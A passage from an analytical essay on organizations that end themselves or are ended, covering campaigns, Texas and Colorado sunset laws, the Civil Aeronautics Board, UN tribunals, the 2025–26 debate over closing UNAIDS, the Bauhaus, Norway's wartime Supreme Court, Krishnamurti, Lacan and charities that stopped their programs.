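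The British campaign closed at the end of 2000, as promised. By then 22 countries had qualified for relief, but the campaign's list had 52. It had not reached its aim, so it belongs with the limited-life foundations as much as with the campaigns that closed because they had won. The deadline did help the campaign by giving churches and trade unions with little else in common a reason to act together, and by giving politicians a date by which to answer.

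Many campaigners in debtor countries did not accept that the debt issue was settled at the millennium. In 1999 groups from Africa, Asia and Latin America had formed a network, Jubilee South, which argued that much of the debt was illegitimate and that their countries should refuse to pay it. The people living with the debt were less ready to stop than the organizers in London, much as Douglass and Remond had been less ready than Garrison. They were not necessarily right, but they knew things about the unfinished work that a head office could miss.

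Realizing Rights, a human rights group that ended its work in December 2010 after eight years, set a closing date for a different reason. It tried to bring human rights into decisions about trade, health, work and climate change. Since no one could say when that work would be finished, the group needed a fixed date to close. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, founded it as she left her post as the United Nations' human rights chief.

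The closing date was less firm at the start than later descriptions imply. In 2002, UN News' *Outgoing UN human rights chief to head Ethical Globalization Initiative* described the venture, under its original name, as a 15-month project. Robinson and her colleagues must therefore have extended it at least once, and by several years, before they settled on 2010, and they kept to that date. In its last months, the group brought human rights and development workers together to record what they had learned. The Center for Economic and Social Rights' *Human Rights and Development* (2010) reports on one of these meetings, at the end of which Robinson asked the Center to continue the discussion.

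Researchers later studied the group's leadership, strategy and closure by interviewing its founder, staff and board members, as well as outsiders who had worked with it. They concluded that the "time-bound organization" might be a distinct form of charity, with both benefits and difficulties. They suggested that other charities consider it when a leader is leaving, outside conditions threaten them, or they are already thinking about a merger. Because the study covered one group and had no comparison group, it can show that the form is workable but not that it gets better results.

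NonProfit PRO reported that Water Advocates, an American group, was also closing that month as planned, and that both groups had wanted to avoid adding permanently to the number of charities. In *The Advantages of Time-Limited Nonprofits*, West (2010) reported that the leaders of both groups thought a limited life had changed their office culture, reduced turf battles with similar groups, and left them free to speak their minds. This is plausible, since a director who will not need a grant in three years' time can risk annoying a donor, and rivals have less to fear from a group that will soon close. But the leaders were describing their own success, and West's article does not give their rivals' views.

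Two specialists interviewed by Devex agreed that the best way to close an organization is to plan its ending from the start. Their example was WaterSHED, which worked to build a market for toilets and other sanitation products in Cambodia. It gave itself ten years and closed in 2021. A deadline suited its approach unusually well because local businesses were supposed to keep selling the toilets after it closed.

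### Starting again under another name

Several of these campaigns had successors. When the Association Against the Prohibition Amendment closed, members of its executive committee agreed to keep meeting in case the Constitution needed defending again. In August 1934 several of its leaders and donors, including Stayton, Raskob and Irénée du Pont, helped launch the American Liberty League to oppose President Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. Jouett Shouse, the Association's last president, became president of the League.

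The du Ponts had favored repeal partly because they hoped alcohol taxes would replace income taxes, so their interests had always been wider than the Association's. They could have given the Association a new purpose, as the leaders of the March of Dimes later did with their organization. But many supporters of repeal had voted for Roosevelt, who had campaigned for it. Because the Association dissolved, its leaders could not use its members' names against him and had to recruit members for the League from scratch, and relatively few people joined. Roosevelt carried 46 of the 48 states in 1936, and the League faded and closed in 1940.

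One reason to dissolve, even when the leaders plan to take up a new cause, is that a new organization has to win its own supporters and donors, and their willingness to join is some evidence that the new purpose is worth pursuing. An old organization that changes its purpose keeps its mailing list and reputation even if its supporters would not have chosen the new cause. The disadvantage of starting again is delay, which matters if the cause is urgent.

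Soon after Jubilee 2000 closed, some of its British supporters set up a short campaign called Drop the Debt, aimed at the July 2001 summit of the leading industrial countries. Others formed the Jubilee Debt Campaign, which still exists as Debt Justice. In 2005 the governments of those industrial countries agreed to cancel much of what the poorest countries owed to the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. The successor campaigns make the closing look more like a reorganization than an end, though the many churches and charities in the coalition could leave without a quarrel.

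Robinson, too, started a new organization as Realizing Rights closed. The Mary Robinson Foundation's *Mary Robinson establishes a new Foundation in Ireland* announced a Dublin charity with its own trustees, devoted to human rights and climate change. The foundation continued the old group's work on climate justice, one of its five subjects. Realizing Rights left the other four to its partners.

The American Anti-Slavery Society had no immediate successor. In 1909, when Black Southerners were almost entirely shut out of voting, Black and white reformers founded the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People. Oswald Garrison Villard, who drafted the public appeal for it, was William Lloyd Garrison's grandson.

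## Public agencies and the rules that end them

The members of a campaign can vote to disband it, but the head of a public agency who thinks its work is done can only ask the legislature to end it. Legislators have little reason to act, because the agency's staff and clients will fight an abolition bill, while the taxpayers who would save a few cents each will probably never hear of it. Under a sunset clause, the agency closes on a set date unless legislators vote to renew it.

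### How a sunset clause works

In Texas, the legislature writes an abolition date into the law that governs an agency. As the date approaches, the staff of the Sunset Advisory Commission evaluate the agency and recommend changes. The Commission, made up of ten legislators and two members of the public, hears testimony and decides what to propose to the full legislature. The agency closes unless the legislature then passes a bill to continue it. In Colorado, an agency that the legislature fails to renew gets one more year to wind up its affairs. If it has issued licenses that run past that year, it must refund part of the fee.

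When one chamber of a legislature wants to keep an agency and the other wants to end it, the agency normally continues, because both chambers must pass a law to abolish it. Under a sunset clause the agency ends, because continuing it is what requires a law. If the chambers agree, the clause forces them to vote but doesn't change the result.

Requiring renewal also gives leverage to anyone who can block a bill. In 2017 the Texas Legislature finished its regular session without renewing the Texas Medical Board, which licenses the state's doctors, though hardly anyone wanted to abolish it. The lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, had used the renewal to press for unrelated bills on property taxes and on transgender people's use of public bathrooms, and the governor had to call a special session to keep the board open.

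The Alien and Sedition Acts of 1798 contained a clause that ended the law on a set date, as the Mercatus Center notes. The term "sunset" came later, apparently from Colorado in the 1970s, according to LegiSource's *Sunset Review*. Members of Common Cause, a citizens' group that campaigns for open government, drafted the first general sunset law, which Colorado passed in 1976. McMurtry (2002) reports in *Federal Sunset Proposals* that 36 states had some version of it by 1982.

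### What the reviews ended

Texas has kept the best-known record. According to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews*, the state has carried out 603 reviews since 1977. It has abolished 42 agencies and programs outright, fewer than one a year, and abolished another 54 while transferring or consolidating their work. About 7 percent of reviews therefore led to outright abolition and 9 percent to reorganization. The share of agencies abolished outright must be higher than 7 percent, because the state reviews the same agency again every decade or so.

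Complete abolitions also seem to have become rarer relative to reorganizations. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative research group, earlier counted 37 agencies completely abolished and 41 transferred. If the two counts use the same categories, only 5 of the 18 endings since then were complete abolitions.

Some bodies now go through the review without facing abolition. In the 2024–25 cycle, the review was only an audit for nine of the 12 entities, which were exempt from abolition according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Final Results of Sunset Reviews 2024-25* (2025). Where an abolition date exists, legislators can easily postpone it. A bill in the Texas Legislature would give the state's Higher Education Coordinating Board four more years by replacing 2025 with 2029.

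Critics say sunset reviews take a lot of work and close few agencies. In Colorado's first round, the legislature closed only a few small boards, and reviewing them cost far more than their budgets. South Dakota suspended its sunset law in 1979, and North Carolina had given up automatic termination by the early 1980s, according to The Book of the States' *Summary of Sunset Legislation*. The Cato Institute's *Sunrises Without Sunsets*, written in the mid-1990s, called sunset clauses "not very effective" in practice, even though Cato favored smaller government and would have liked them to work. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* describes the research on these laws' effects as mixed.

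The Texas Public Policy Foundation complains that a process meant to shrink government can enlarge it, because legislators have to pass the renewal bill and interest groups can attach their own measures to it.

The Texas commission estimates that the state has gained $17 for every dollar it has spent on the commission since 1985. It puts the total gain at $1.1 billion, a small sum over five decades in a state that now spends well over $100 billion a year. Much of that money probably came from changes to agencies that survived. The commission also reports that the Legislature has adopted 80 percent of its recommendations since 2001. The law also succeeds when an agency improves to avoid abolition, which a count of abolitions doesn't measure.

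Sunset reviews may therefore be a reasonable way to supervise agencies, but they are a weak way to find and close those that have finished their work, partly because nobody in the process is responsible for arguing that the work is done. In Colorado, an advisory committee nearing its end date must report its spending, its meetings, the results of its proposals and why the state should continue it, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *The Sunset Process*. A committee that believed it had finished would have to say so without being asked. If legislators renew the committee, they may do so without setting another end date.

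### The Civil Aeronautics Board

The Civil Aeronautics Board is the best-known American agency to close on a date set by law. It closed under a statute written specifically for it, after its own chairman had argued against its powers. In 1938, when many people feared that young airlines would ruin one another by competing, Congress created the agency that became the Board. Airlines needed the Board's permission to fly a route between states or to change a fare. In forty years it admitted no new airline to the main long-distance business. Airlines that flew only within Texas or California were outside its control, and they charged roughly half as much for flights of similar length.

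Senator Edward Kennedy's 1975 hearings drew attention to those fares. That July, a special team of the Board's own staff recommended that Congress phase out controls on routes and fares within three to five years. Merton would not have expected this recommendation from people trained to apply those controls. The Board's chairman, John Robson, endorsed reform the following year.

Alfred Kahn, a Cornell economist who had written a standard work on regulation, took over as chairman in June 1977 and pushed much harder. Without waiting for Congress, the Board began approving deep discounts and letting several airlines onto routes where it would once have allowed only one. Airline profits still rose in 1978, which weakened the industry's argument that competition would destroy it. Some airlines also came to prefer a new law to the uncertainty of what Kahn might do next.

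President Jimmy Carter signed the Airline Deregulation Act in October 1978. It ended the Civil Aeronautics Board's power over domestic routes at the end of 1981 and over domestic fares a year later, and it abolished the Board itself on January 1, 1985. Alfred Kahn, the Board's chairman, left in the month of the signing to advise Carter on inflation, so his successors ran the agency for its last six years and closed it on schedule.

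The order of these steps probably helped. By 1985 the Board had been without its main powers for at least two years, and few airlines had any reason to fight for its remaining functions. Those functions still mattered to some people, though, and Congress had to assign them elsewhere.

| The Board's work | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Choosing which airlines flew domestic routes | Ended at the close of 1981 |
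| Controlling domestic fares | Ended at the start of 1983 |
| International routes and fares | Department of Transportation, 1985 |
| Subsidized flights to small towns | Department of Transportation, 1985 |
| Protecting passengers from unfair practices | Department of Transportation, 1985 |
| Setting airlines' pay for domestic mail | Postal Service, 1985 |
| Approving airline mergers | Department of Transportation, 1985, then the Justice Department, 1989 |

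The 1978 Act did not transfer one of these duties, the Board's power to protect passengers. Congress corrected the omission in October 1984, three months before the Board was due to close, by passing a law that gave the power to the Department of Transportation.

The transfer of authority over mergers went less well. In 1986 the Department of Transportation approved Northwest's purchase of Republic and TWA's purchase of Ozark, although the Justice Department objected that each pair competed heavily at a shared hub. The small-town subsidy was due to expire ten years after the 1978 Act. Congress extended it and later removed the limit, so the program has continued for decades after the Board closed.

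Congress decided to close the Board, but the case is about as close to self-termination as an agency can come under American law. The chairman, Kahn, had sought to end the powers that justified the Board's existence, and some of its staff had recommended this before he arrived. Kahn also had little to lose, because he had a professorship to go back to and his reputation as an economist rested on the ideas he was applying.

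### Bodies built to be temporary

Congress designed the Resolution Trust Corporation to be temporary. Hundreds of American savings and loan associations, which took government-insured deposits and made home loans, failed in the 1980s. In August 1989 Congress created the Corporation to take over the failed associations, pay the depositors and sell the associations' assets. It handled 747 associations with combined assets of nearly $400 billion.

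The Resolution Trust Corporation was originally due to close at the end of 1996. A 1993 law moved the date forward to the end of 1995, and the Corporation met it. Congress also twice extended the period in which the Corporation could take on newly failed associations, originally set to end in 1992, because more kept failing. Congress could have used those failures as a reason to extend the Corporation's life too, but another agency could take the remaining work. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a permanent agency that insures bank deposits, took over the unsold assets and unfinished lawsuits. Many of the Resolution Trust Corporation's employees had come from there. Congress made all of these decisions, and the Resolution Trust Corporation's managers only carried them out.

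The UN Security Council created the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia in 1993 to try people accused of war crimes there. In the early 2000s, the tribunal's judges proposed a plan for finishing its work, and in 2003 the Council adopted a timetable to end investigations in 2004, trials in 2008 and all other work in 2010. The tribunal closed on December 31, 2017, seven years late.

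The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had good reason to run past 2010, the end date in its timetable, because it could not try suspects who were still at large. Police arrested Radovan Karadžić, the wartime leader of the Bosnian Serbs, in 2008, and his military commander Ratko Mladić in 2011. If the tribunal had kept strictly to its timetable, a fugitive could have escaped its judgment by hiding until 2010. The judges reduced their caseload by sending lesser cases to courts in the region. By the time it closed, the tribunal had accounted for all 161 people it had indicted.

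A court leaves more duties behind when it closes than most organizations do. Convicted people appeal, prisoners apply for early release, and witnesses who testified in secret need protection for the rest of their lives. In 2010 the UN Security Council created a successor, the International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals, to do this work for the Yugoslavia tribunal and a similar one for Rwanda. The Mechanism heard Mladić's appeal and confirmed his life sentence in 2021. It also held a complete retrial of two Serbian security officials.

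The Council wanted the Mechanism to be "small, temporary and efficient" and gave it an initial four years. After that, it continues for two years at a time following each review, unless the Council decides otherwise. This is the reverse of a sunset clause, because the body continues if the Council does nothing. Any of the five permanent members can veto a decision to end it. This is a sensible way to protect witnesses, but it also makes the Mechanism harder to close than an ordinary Texas agency.

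### The proposal to end UNAIDS

The question of closing a UN body came up again in 2025, this time over UNAIDS, whose work was plainly unfinished. UNAIDS began operating in 1996 and coordinates the efforts on HIV of its eleven cosponsors, which are ten UN agencies and the World Bank. It has its own secretariat and a board that includes governments, the cosponsors and nongovernmental organizations. The board is under the UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC).

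UNAIDS had already planned for its own closure. In June 2025, its executive director, Winnie Byanyima, and the head of the International Labour Organization presented the board with a new operating model that would cut the secretariat's staff by more than half. If the epidemic was moving in the right direction by the end of 2027, UNAIDS could hand more of its work to the cosponsors and countries. According to Devex, the document included a promise of a further plan in June 2027 "with a view to closing down the UNAIDS Secretariat by 2030".

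This was close to self-termination, although a collapse in funding had forced much of it. By September, the plan had become vaguer. UNAIDS (2025) described the aim as "eventually closing down the UNAIDS Secretariat in its current form", which no longer gave a year and which a smaller secretariat under another name would meet.

On September 18, 2025, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, published a 45-page plan to restructure the UN system. In one sentence of it, he proposed closing UNAIDS by the end of 2026 and having other UN bodies absorb its expertise in 2027. Board members and donor governments told Health Policy Watch that they had not expected this (*With Future of UNAIDS in Question, Top Official Says ‘Very Difficult’*). In a statement that UNAIDS (2025) published a week later, the board's leading members pointed out that Guterres's proposals were not binding and that the governing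 bodies would decide the matter.

The most pressing argument for closing UNAIDS was financial. The United States had supplied 73 percent of international funding for HIV work and abruptly withdrew it early in 2025. UNAIDS expected an income of about $68 million that year, according to a report by its oversight committee (UNAIDS, 2025). The UN as a whole was also short of cash. Another argument was that UNAIDS duplicated other agencies' work. The World Health Organization, UNICEF and the other cosponsors have their own HIV programs and offices in more than 130 countries, and the UN runs nothing quite like UNAIDS for any other disease. *UN80* (Usher, 2025) reports that Anders Nordström, a Swedish global health specialist, supported closing it but was surprised by the speed.

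Opponents replied that the epidemic was not over. UNAIDS defines ending AIDS as a public health threat as cutting new infections and deaths by 90 percent from 2010 levels by 2030. By 2025, infections had fallen 43 percent and deaths 56 percent, and nearly 9 million of the 40.9 million people living with HIV were not on treatment, according to figures in Xinhua's *UN General Assembly adopts political declaration on HIV/AIDS* (2026). The declaration passed by 149 votes to 8 in June 2026, and in it governments admitted that the world was not on track.

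Several campaign groups wanted progress toward the target to decide when UNAIDS would end. STOPAIDS's *UK civil society and community statement on UNAIDS and UN80 Report* (2025) accepted that UNAIDS should merge with the World Health Organization, but only once the world had reached the target or come very close. In *A critical time for UNAIDS*, Murphy reports that her employer, the charity Frontline AIDS, told the board much the same before Guterres made his proposal.

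The epidemic is unfinished, so someone has to do the work, but a separate secretariat may not be the best body to do it. Garrison had made a similar point about the Anti-Slavery Society. The opponents had a stronger argument, which was that the cosponsors, the likely successors, were losing money too. An official at one of them told Devex, "We cannot take on more work with less money." In October 2025, 54 African governments objected to the proposal. Christine Stegling, a deputy director of UNAIDS, said their complaint was about timing, because funding was collapsing and the UN wanted to remove the people in each country who helped governments cope.

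Some of the other objections came from people who might lose a job or a board seat. The UNAIDS staff association regretted talk of closing the program before the "finishing line". The nongovernmental organizations on the board insisted that preserving UNAIDS "is not about protecting an institution" in the UNAIDS PCB NGO Delegation's *With the HIV response in crisis, UNAIDS must not be sunset in 2026* (2025). If UNAIDS closed, they would lose a role in governance that they have in no other UN body. That role may well be worth keeping for the sake of people with HIV, whose views governments long ignored. Paul Zubeil, a German health official, explained the proposal more cynically. He said that a small joint program was easy to close, and that closing it would look like reform while the UN's big agencies carried on.

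The board reaffirmed its slower plan in October 2025 and decided in December to appoint a working group on the next steps. Under UNAIDS's *Terms of Reference* (2026), the group's members worked unpaid and as individuals, and had to withdraw from any matter in which they had a conflict of interest. Members nominated by a cosponsor could not be involved in governing the program. These rules helped keep private stakes out of the decision. In April 2026, the UN leadership's *UN80 Initiative Progress and Next Steps* (United Nations, 2026) still listed the end of UNAIDS as the objective. The working group rejected an end-of-2026 closure and looked instead at a smaller secretariat, a hub inside another UN body, or a merger.

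On October 26, 2026, the board unanimously chose to keep UNAIDS, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). The secretariat will shrink to a hub for advocacy, coordination, tracking progress against targets, and supporting communities affected by HIV, while the cosponsors do the technical work. The secretariat's staff had already fallen from 608 to 294, with only 19 people left at the Geneva headquarters, according to Cullinan's *UNAIDS Board Rejects ‘Sunsetting’, Opting Instead For Transformation* (2026). The 2026 budget was $85.1 million.

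The board was probably right to refuse the 2026 date. With fourteen months' notice and no cosponsor able to pay for the work, much of it would have stopped. The case for a permanent secretariat is weaker, and the board didn't have to settle that question.

Much else is undecided. The board's chair must bring the decision to ECOSOC, which has the final say over the program's mandate, and cosponsors such as the World Health Organization may have to make their own decisions. A transition team must work out what the smaller body will cost. Byanyima's term ends in December 2026, so someone else will have to carry out the plan. In November, health ministers from southern Africa warned that disruptive reform could endanger the 2030 goal, as UNAIDS (2026) reported. Accounts of the October meeting mention no closing date for the new hub. The General Assembly will next review progress against AIDS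 in 2031, a year after the secretariat would have closed under the June 2025 plan.

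## Groups that dissolved because their purpose had been compromised

Organizations that dissolve because their purpose has been compromised leave their work unfinished, and usually some of their members want to continue. These closings are rarer and harder to defend than those of campaigns that had won or foundations that had spent their money. They are also the closest precedents for what critics ask AI companies to do. The standard objection is that closing leaves the work to worse people, an argument defenders of AI companies also make about rivals. What happened after each closing gives some evidence on whether the objection is right.

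### The Bauhaus

Walter Gropius founded the Bauhaus, a state school of art and design, in Weimar in 1919. It depended on grants from politicians, and after the 1924 elections in the state of Thuringia, a hostile majority gave the teachers notice. On December 26 the teachers announced that the school would close the following April, according to Bauhaus-Archiv's *14 Years of Bauhaus* (2025). The city of Dessau took over the school before then, and nearly all of the senior teachers moved there.

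In 1931 the Nazi party became the largest on Dessau's council, after promising to cut off the Bauhaus's grants and demolish its buildings. In August 1932 the council voted 20 to 5 to end teaching at the school. The Social Democrats, who had protected the school until then, abstained. The school's director, the architect Ludwig Mies van der Rohe, reopened it in a former telephone factory in Berlin as a private college with 114 students.

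Police searched the Bauhaus's factory building on April 11, 1933, detained 32 students for a time and sealed the building. The school could no longer collect fees, its income from licensing designs was falling, and Dessau canceled an agreement to pay the teachers' wages. That July, the staff voted unanimously to close the school. *Herr Mies van der Rohe proposed to close Bauhaus*, an article by the furniture retailer smow, draws on the minutes of the meeting. Those present were Mies, Josef Albers, Ludwig Hilberseimer, Wassily Kandinsky, Walter Peterhans, Lilly Reich and someone the minutes call only "Walther". Mies recorded that the finances were "so negative that a redevelopment of Bauhaus cannot be considered".

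The minutes recording the school's closure are dated July 20, a day before the Gestapo's letter setting terms for reopening. The school would have to replace Kandinsky and Hilberseimer with teachers who had "a basis in the National Socialist ideology" and write a curriculum to suit the new state. *How the memory of the Bauhaus was rescued from oblivion* (Lowis, 2025) adds that the regime would tolerate only "non-Bolshevist, Aryan members". Mies had been negotiating with the Gestapo for months and probably knew roughly what the terms would be. After the war he said that the permission arrived first and the teachers then closed the school over champagne, but the dates contradict that order.

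The Bauhaus teachers did refuse to run a Nazi school, but the outcome was mostly decided before they voted, because the building had been sealed and the school had almost no income. Mies wrote to the students in August that the school was closing for economic reasons, which was true and also prudent under a dictatorship. He was still willing to deal with the regime. He kept looking for work in Germany for several years, and in 1934 he signed a public declaration of support for Hitler.

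No Nazi version of the Bauhaus ever opened, but events in Weimar, the school's first home, show what could have happened to it. A state college of architecture had stayed on there after the Bauhaus left, and in 1930 a Nazi minister handed it to Paul Schultze-Naumburg, an architect who wrote about art and race. Schultze-Naumburg had Oskar Schlemmer's Bauhaus murals painted over. If the Berlin school had reopened on the Gestapo's terms, the regime could also have used the Bauhaus's famous name.

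The teachers took their methods abroad, Albers to Black Mountain College in North Carolina and László Moholy-Nagy, who had left in 1928, to a New Bauhaus in Chicago. But closing the school could not prevent its graduates from using their training for the Nazi regime. Klassik Stiftung Weimar's *Bauhaus and National Socialism* records that at least 21 Bauhaus students died in ghettos and concentration camps, but that the regime did not target most former members. Some of them designed its propaganda exhibitions, its film posters and busts of Hitler.

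### The Norwegian Supreme Court

The judges of Norway's Supreme Court had a freer choice, because they still had their salaries and their building, and the regime wanted the younger ones to stay. They cooperated at first. After Germany invaded in April 1940 and the king and cabinet fled, the court appointed a council, with German agreement, to run the occupied areas (Norwegian parliament, *When dictatorship supplanted democracy*). That September the German commissioner, Josef Terboven, banned every party except Vidkun Quisling's Nasjonal Samling, the Norwegian Nazi party, and chose ministers mostly from its members.

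The legal scholar Hans Petter Graver describes what happened next in a chapter of Venema's *Supreme Courts Under Nazi Occupation* (2022). In November the new justice minister, Sverre Riisnæs, gave himself the power to choose the lay judges in Norwegian courts. On December 6 he lowered the judges' retirement age from 70 to 65, but kept the right to make exceptions. Eight of the Supreme Court's eighteen judges were over 65, so they could now stay only if he allowed it. When the court protested, Terboven replied that Norwegian courts could not review the legality of anything the occupation authorities enacted. On December 12 all eighteen judges resigned, writing that they could not accept this "without acting in contradiction with our duties".

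Riisnæs dismissed the eight older judges, then called in the other ten one at a time and ordered them to stay. All ten refused, although only judges over 65 had a right to a pension. Their refusal is better evidence of principle than anything in the Bauhaus minutes. Graver found that nobody punished the judges for resigning, but a February 1941 newspaper report, *Nazis Above Law in Norway*, said that Quisling's followers had arrested two of them, including the chief justice, Paal Berg, for unknown reasons.

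A court, like an agency, cannot dissolve itself. The judges could only resign together, as OpenAI's employees threatened to do in 2023, and leave the court for someone else to staff. Riisnæs had started looking for new judges in November, before the quarrel came to a head. Probably more than eighteen people turned him down, but eight accepted and began work on January 4, 1941. Fourteen of the fifteen who eventually served belonged to Nasjonal Samling or soon joined it.

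The judges who took over were worse, and some of what they did was bad. They ruled that courts could not question whether the occupier's measures were necessary. They raised the penalty for dodging forced labor from a fine to thirty days in prison. In January 1942 they gave Quisling a legal opinion that he could form a government. In one custody case they overturned every earlier ruling, taking a boy from his mother and giving him to his Nazi father.

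Most of their work, however, was ordinary. The court received 276 new cases in 1941 and 324 in 1943, compared with 348 in 1939, and usually followed the old judges' precedents. When Quisling wanted parliament declared defunct, his own judges concluded that it was not. They also upheld a mild sentence for a Jewish shopkeeper in Tromsø who had sold clothes to German soldiers without ration coupons, but the Germans then arrested him.

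Graver suspects that the old judges, had they stayed, would have had to give way on judicial review and would then have behaved much like their successors. Courts that did stay provide a rough check:

| Court | What the judges did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Resigned together in December 1940 | Party members replaced them and accepted the occupier's laws |
| Netherlands | Stayed, after the Germans suspended their Jewish president | Ruled that Dutch courts could not review the occupier's laws |
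| France (Conseil d'État) | Stayed under the Vichy government | Read anti-Jewish laws more harshly than the wording required |
| Belgium | Stayed, but threatened to strike | Won back a suspended judge's post and published a protest against forced labor |

The French judges served a French government that many of them supported, so theirs is the least comparable case. The Belgians gained the most by staying, but they got the suspended judge back only by threatening to stop work. Belgian judges had gone on strike in 1918, and the Germans had replaced them with German courts, an outcome their successors badly wanted to avoid repeating. The Norwegians gave up any such bargaining power when they left, a protest that, as Venema observes, a court can make only once.

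The resignation probably did little harm to Norwegians on trial. German courts and a special party tribunal tried nearly all the resistance cases, so the old judges would have had few chances to protect anyone. Berg had also told lower-court judges to stay at their posts, so trained judges continued to hear ordinary cases. Graver thinks the resignation helped convince Norwegians that Quisling's government was illegitimate. Berg later became a leader of the resistance. The surviving judges returned to their seats in 1945 and heard the appeals of the men who had replaced them, including the replacement court's president, who received a life sentence. The decision to resign looks so good partly because Germany lost; if the occupation had lasted thirty years, the replacements would have become the established Supreme Court of Norway.

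### Krishnamurti and Lacan

Outsiders forced the Bauhaus teachers and the Norwegian judges to decide whether to continue. Jiddu Krishnamurti and Jacques Lacan each concluded that the problem was in the organization he led.

The Theosophical Society, a spiritual movement headquartered in India, founded the Order of the Star in the East in 1911 to prepare for the coming of a World Teacher. Its leaders expected the Teacher to be Krishnamurti, then a boy, and made him head of the Order. He dissolved it on August 3, 1929, at age 34, in front of 3,000 members at their annual camp in Ommen, the Netherlands.

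Krishnamurti's speech, published as *Truth is a pathless land* (1929), begins with a joke. The devil and a friend see a man pick up a piece of truth. The friend says this is bad news for the devil, who replies that he is going to help the man organize it. Krishnamurti argued that no organization can lead people to truth, and that his followers had come to depend on him when they should have been changing themselves. He told them that the decision to dissolve the group was a matter "neither for rejoicing nor for sadness".

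Jiddu Krishnamurti dissolved the Order of the Star without asking for a vote. Annie Besant, the president of the Theosophical Society and his former guardian, had more reason than anyone to object, but *Star of the East*, a press report from that week, says she called the dissolution a logical step, given his views. According to the report, she also said that trusts would continue to publish his writings.

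Krishnamurti also gave up property. A Dutch baron, Philip van Pallandt, had given the movement a castle and a large estate at Ommen, and after the dissolution van Pallandt got back the castle and all the land except the campsite. Returning the estate fits Krishnamurti's stated reasons better than a wish only to be free of the Theosophists, since he could have achieved that by renaming the Order and keeping the land.

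He continued to speak at Ommen for another decade, however, and lectured around the world until his death in 1986. Foundations in his name later ran schools in several countries, and around 1970 he became involved in a long legal dispute with an old associate over the body that published his work. Critics can fairly call this an indirect return to organized religion. His defenders can answer that the speech was aimed at organizations that claim to lead people to truth, and that a publisher or a school need not make that claim.

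In his speech, Krishnamurti told the members that they were free to form another organization and wait for someone else. Nobody else drew a comparable following among the Theosophists. The Order had existed to present Krishnamurti himself, so rivals had very little to take over once he left.

Lacan, the most influential French psychoanalyst of his time, founded the École freudienne de Paris in 1964. The international psychoanalytic association would admit his previous society only if he stopped training analysts. His own school did not screen people who wanted to become analysts, but full members went through a long assessment before Lacan himself accepted them, according to the journal article *Jacques Lacan and French Psychiatry*.

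On January 5, 1980, Lacan, then 78, wrote to the members that he was dissolving the school. He said it had failed in its task of restoring the sharp edge of Freud's discovery, and that deviations and compromises had dulled the work (Lacan, 1980). In the same letter he invited anyone who wanted to continue with him to apply in writing, and promised to publish the first approved names within ten days.

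A letter could not legally dissolve a French association. Some members went to court, and the school formally ended only when an assembly voted to dissolve it that September. Ten years later, in Le Monde, the members' lawyer, Daniel Soulez-Larivière, compared the school to a Platonic republic and doubted that anyone had ever carried idealism further (quoted in Lacan Quotidien, 1990). About a thousand people wrote to Lacan asking to follow him, more than the old school had as members. By January 1981 he had a new school, the École de la Cause freudienne, and he died that September.

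Lacan may have acted on principle. He had always held that a school of psychoanalysis exists to keep a way of working alive, and that analysts in a group tend to settle into defending their rank. On that view, a founder should break up the group when it stops doing its work, even if he starts another the next day. But the way he carried out the dissolution weakens this case, because he chose who came back and kept his name, his teaching and his most loyal followers, while his opponents had to apply to him or leave. Krishnamurti, by contrast, announced that he wanted no followers.

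Lacan therefore seems to have dissolved the school mainly to shed opponents, whatever he believed about Freud. He was also ill, and the people around him may have shaped the decision, including his son-in-law Jacques-Alain Miller, who became a leader of the new school. No neutral party has told the story. Even its best-known historian, Élisabeth Roudinesco, belonged to the school from 1969 until it dissolved, as Turkle mentions in a review of her work. Former members split into several rival groups, each of which could see the others as the worse people who had taken over.

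When a founder dissolves an organization on principle and then starts another, Lacan's case suggests asking, as a rough test, who controls admission to the new one.

### Charities that acted on their own evidence

A charity can also learn from its own data that its work does too little good. No Lean Season lent farm laborers in rural Bangladesh roughly $20 each to travel and look for work during the months when there was little farm work at home. The program began with unusually strong evidence. In an experiment between 2008 and 2011, researchers offered households small grants or loans to make such a trip. Those that received the money were much more likely to send someone away to work, and they ate considerably more, according to *Exited Programs*, an account by the American charity Evidence Action. Evidence Action helped repeat the study in 2014, with positive results, and then built No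 Lean Season on it.

GiveWell, which recommends charities based on evidence, named No Lean Season one of its nine top charities at the end of 2017. A trial of that year's program, run on a much larger scale, then suggested that the loans had not led more people to migrate. Without extra migration, the loans could not raise incomes as the charity intended. GiveWell's *Update on No Lean Season's top charity status* explains that GiveWell and Evidence Action agreed in 2018 that the program should come off the list, and Evidence Action stopped seeking money for it. NPR's *Why This Charity Isn't Afraid To Say It Failed* (2019) presented the pause as an attempt to set an example.

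Researchers later traced much of the trouble to the loan officers, who had tended to lend to people who would have migrated anyway. The staff made the loans correctly but lost sight of what the loans were for, a pattern Merton would have recognized.

Evidence Action's *The Greatest Hits of 2019* lists both the disappointing trial results and the loss of a local partner as reasons for ending the program. In January 2019 Evidence Action told the Global Innovation Fund, one of its funders, that people who may have traveled on its subsidies had died, and it later reported alleged financial impropriety in the Bangladesh operation. The fund suspended its grant, according to its *No Lean Season*. Evidence Action dropped the local partner that ran the program and ended the program that June. GiveWell reports that losing the partner was the deciding factor, and that Evidence Action decided without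 waiting for the results of a further trial from 2018. If the partnership had survived, the program might well have continued until those results came in.

Evidence Action judged that rebuilding its seasonal migration program with a new partner would take effort better used on other work. It did not conclude that paying for seasonal migration never works.

Evidence Action kept running its large deworming and safe water programs after No Lean Season closed. Closing a program is much easier than closing an organization, because the people who decide keep their jobs and board seats and can move staff and money to other work. Their private stake, P in the earlier illustration, is small. No Lean Season shows that a charity can act on bad news about one of its projects, but it does not show that the charity would close itself in response to the same news.

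The Maternal Health Initiative closed itself. Its founders came through the 2022 program of Charity Entrepreneurship, an incubator that matches would-be founders with each other and gives them training and seed money. The incubator's researchers had recommended giving contraceptive advice to women who had just given birth, as potentially one of the cheapest ways to save the lives of mothers and babies. The charity tried adding this advice to postnatal check-ups in Ghana, and separately to child welfare clinic visits there. The pilots ended in December 2023. The first may have increased contraceptive use, but the second had no significant effect.

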